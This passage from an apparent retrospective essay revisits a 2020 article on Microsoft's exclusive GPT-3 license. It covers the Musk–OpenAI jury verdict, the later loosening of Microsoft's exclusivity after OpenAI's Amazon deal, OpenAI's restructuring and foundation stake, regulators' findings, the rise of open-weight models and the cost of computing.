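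OpenAI also denied that there was any promise to break. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports its position that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. In closing arguments, its lawyer Sarah Eddy said no evidence showed that Musk had placed restrictions on his donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk had admitted that he did not have a lawyer set conditions. He relied instead on the founding charter's clause against private gain, which is better evidence than a donor's memory but does not mention exclusive licenses. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that Musk's company xAI had not open-sourced its latest models, which may make him a hypocrite but has no bearing on what OpenAI promised in 2015.

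### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Local News Matters explained that the claim against Microsoft then failed automatically, because Microsoft could not be liable for aiding a breach once the breach claim had failed.

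Musk's post about GPT-3 may have contributed to his loss in court, and Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026), mentioned his tweets when it celebrated the result. But the jury gave no reasons for its verdict, and it had heard plenty of other evidence that Musk knew about OpenAI's for-profit plans, including a 2018 term sheet that Altman had sent him.

Dechert also wrote that the jury had found OpenAI and its founders "not liable" for breaching a charitable trust. This is misleading because the jurors never considered whether there had been a breach. FindLaw pointed out that they also did not address whether anyone had misled Musk. Even a ruling in his favor would not have settled the argument over GPT-3, because he was suing over the terms of his own donations and OpenAI's turn toward profit. The license was only a small part of the evidence.

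Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would find it difficult, because when he should have known about his claim is a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only a narrow legal question about timing. On 26 May, Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the case, on whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken competition law (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

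## How have the article's prediction and warnings held up?

Hao's prediction came true. Microsoft later held exclusive rights to OpenAI's models in general, until April 2026. Her two warnings, that OpenAI was now serving Microsoft and that AI was concentrating power, are harder to judge.

### From one model to all of them

Microsoft began to use its license in 2021, when it built GPT-3 into Power Apps, its tool for making business software, to turn plain-language requests into code. That June, its subsidiary GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. By the end of the year, Microsoft was also selling GPT-3 to selected Azure customers, with what The Batch described as safety monitoring to catch misuse.

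Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a third investment, which the press put at $10 billion. Azure was to be OpenAI's only cloud provider. Microsoft then built OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, into its Bing search engine.

The companies gave their clearest public account of Microsoft's rights in October 2025, when they signed a new agreement. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it "continues to have exclusive IP rights" until OpenAI reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, and it kept rights to the models' weights. Hao's prediction that the GPT-3 license was "only the first" was, if anything, too cautious, because she expected more licenses like it and Microsoft got broader rights.

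One of the changes Microsoft listed was that OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models" if they met certain capability criteria. That suggests OpenAI had not been entirely free to publish weights before, which seems to conflict with Musk's testimony that Altman had assured him it was. But OpenAI had already published the weights of two models in August 2025, so either the earlier terms allowed some releases or Microsoft had agreed to an exception.

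### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

OpenAI began buying computing power from Microsoft's rivals before it could sell freely through them. In the summer of 2025 it made a deal to use Google's cloud, and that November it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, and OpenAI would spend another $100 billion with AWS over eight years.

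The companies used a technical distinction to fit this deal around Microsoft's rights. Microsoft had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no record of a customer's work between requests. OpenAI and Amazon planned a "stateful" service, which would keep track of an agent's work so that the agent could use several tools, wait for a person's approval and resume after an interruption. A stateful design has good engineering reasons behind it, but as *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* points out, it also put the service outside Microsoft's exclusive right.

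On the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft still had its exclusive license and that Azure would host any stateless requests arising from the Amazon deal. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon for breach of its exclusive cloud rights, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Microsoft never sued, and on 27 April OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published new partnership terms.

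| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive until AGI; rights last through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
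| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The Amazon deal is the most likely reason for the change, although neither company said so. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* concluded that OpenAI had negotiated away the exclusivity so it could honor its commitments to Amazon. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) wrote that Microsoft seemed to be officially approving what was already happening.

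In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). It also no longer risks losing OpenAI's payments early. Under the October terms, those would have stopped once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI and an independent panel agreed. The Next Web wrongly reported that the decision on AGI had been Microsoft's to make.

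Microsoft's exclusive rights, which began with GPT-3, lasted five years and seven months. Hao set no time limit on her prediction, so the end of those rights doesn't count against it. OpenAI was able to loosen its dependence on Microsoft, but it did so by turning to another of the world's richest companies.

### What Microsoft gained

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI has grown greatly in value. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft had committed $13 billion and paid in $11.8 billion by the end of March 2026, when it held about 27 percent of the company. Microsoft had valued that stake at about $135 billion in October 2025, and told investors the next day that it had "roughly 10Xed" its money.

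Investors have since raised their valuation of OpenAI, to $852 billion by June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and to $1.25 trillion in November. At the November valuation, a 27 percent stake would be worth nearly $340 billion. Microsoft's actual stake is probably somewhat smaller by now because OpenAI has kept issuing new shares, and the gain is on paper until Microsoft sells.

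Microsoft's quarterly accounts show a much more modest gain. In its *FY27 Q1* results, for July to September 2026, the OpenAI investment added $207 million to net income, after reducing it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses, so a rise in OpenAI's market value mostly doesn't appear as income.

Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a customer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the same quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. OpenAI's own revenue was then running at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. An amount equal to roughly four-fifths of that was going to Microsoft, though the two figures may not count revenue in the same way. The circular arrangement that Hao noted in 2020 now operates on a much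 larger scale, but a lot of Microsoft's revenue from it isn't profit because Microsoft has to pay for the data centers.

### What the nonprofit kept

Others besides Microsoft have benefited. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, many of them for free, and OpenAI's employees and other investors have made fortunes. It is harder to say whether the nonprofit, whose interests OpenAI was supposed to put first, has benefited.

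In October 2025, OpenAI turned its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

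The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit no longer has a claim to everything above that cap, and instead shares gains with the other owners from the first dollar. This is probably better for the nonprofit if OpenAI's value stays anywhere near its present level, and worse if OpenAI ever makes the almost unlimited profits its founders had in mind when they set the cap.

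The Foundation has more power than its shares alone would give it. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, which Microsoft cannot do despite its slightly larger stake. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They let it proceed on several conditions:

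- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its structure.

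These protections are stronger than an ordinary company's shareholders would accept, and stronger than anything OpenAI announced with the GPT-3 license. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, and a director who has approved a product for the company may be reluctant to block it on behalf of the charity. The safety condition also might not have applied to a deal like the one in 2020, since choosing who gets an exclusive license is mainly a commercial decision.

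The Foundation has spent very little of its wealth so far. It pledged $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI, but set no deadline. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That $1 billion would be less than 1 percent of what its stake was worth in October 2025. However, nearly all its wealth is in shares of a private company, which are difficult to sell.

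A public listing would make them easier to sell. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 and announced the filing because it expected the news to leak, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In November, Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of that year, without naming a source.

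OpenAI is raising more money. According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), investors transferred $11 billion on 6 November, and up to $9 billion more could follow. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but found less interest than it expected.

Hao's subtitle was wrong to say that OpenAI was "simply" benefiting Microsoft. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that took in about $97 million in its first three years, now holds shares worth well over a thousand times that amount. Whether the public benefits will depend on how the Foundation spends that money and whether it ever uses its powers against the company's commercial interests.

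### What regulators found about Microsoft's influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year examining whether Microsoft had effectively taken over OpenAI, and decided in March 2025 that it had no grounds for a merger investigation. It found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained a higher level of control. Material influence, the lowest of the three levels of control in British merger law, means that one company can affect another's strategy without being able to dictate it.

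This supports a milder version of Musk's complaint that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. According to the regulator, Microsoft already had real influence over OpenAI when it got the GPT-3 license, but OpenAI could still make its own decisions. The regulator was deciding only whether it had jurisdiction, so it did not conclude that the partnership was good or harmless for competition.

Two months earlier, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had published a broader study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained various combinations of revenue shares, exclusive rights, and consultation or control rights, and the AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for AI companies to change providers and for competitors to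 get computing power and skilled engineers. The cloud companies could also see sensitive technical and business information that others could not.

The study identified ways the partnerships might harm competition but did not establish that they had. OpenAI's later deals with Google and Amazon suggest that the lock-in was weaker than the staff feared, at least for a customer of OpenAI's size. A start-up with less to offer Amazon might have found it harder to get out of an exclusive contract.

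### Open models

Other groups soon tried to build their own versions of GPT-3 and give them away. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, released a model with 6 billion parameters in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. Both were useful to researchers but much smaller than GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta released OPT, a family of models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. Meta gave researchers the largest model's weights on request and barred commercial use.

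BLOOM followed in July, with 176 billion parameters. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and more than a thousand researchers took part. They trained the model on a French public supercomputer. Anyone could download the weights under a license that prohibited certain harmful uses.

Models as large as GPT-3 were not necessarily as good. The Hacker News user who thought smaller open models might catch up within a year was right about the trend but too optimistic about the timing. In February 2023, 29 months after the Microsoft deal, Meta reported that a LLaMA model with only 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. Meta initially shared the weights only with approved researchers. By then, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and was about to release GPT-4.

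In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its most capable models closed. The two gpt-oss models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and their license permits commercial use. Because anyone may run them, Amazon could offer them to its cloud customers immediately, even though Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API.

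Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A university or small company can download one far more capable than GPT-3, run it on rented machines and study how it works. Hao did not foresee this, and it is much more access than anyone outside OpenAI and Microsoft had in September 2020. But users still depend on the models' makers, mostly large or well-funded companies, to train new ones.

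### The cost of computing

Hao's warning about the cost of training looks more justified now than when she wrote it. GPT-3's training run cost $12 million at most, but by July 2026 OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, according to a report that Deutscher cites. It had raised $122 billion in March from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon.

Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. That is about $490 million a day, enough for some 40 training runs like GPT-3's. The comparison is loose because the spending covers all of Microsoft's business, but no university or charity has a budget of that size.

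The existing technology giants have outsized influence, as Hao expected, but OpenAI and Anthropic have become giants too. According to Deutscher, Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public, though some of its investors thought that unrealistic. Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thought in April that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI was clearly in the lead any more. Several companies are competing hard at the frontier, which is better than a Microsoft monopoly. Still, the newer companies got there with money and computing power from the older ones, so the number that can afford to take part remains small.

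The United States has begun to provide the public funding for academic research that Hao discussed in MIT Technology Review. In January 2023, a federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later, relying partly on industry donations, including $20 million of Azure credits from Microsoft. The full $2.6 billion is less than Microsoft's capital spending over six days at its 2026 rate. It could let academics study and adapt existing models, but not build frontier models of their own.
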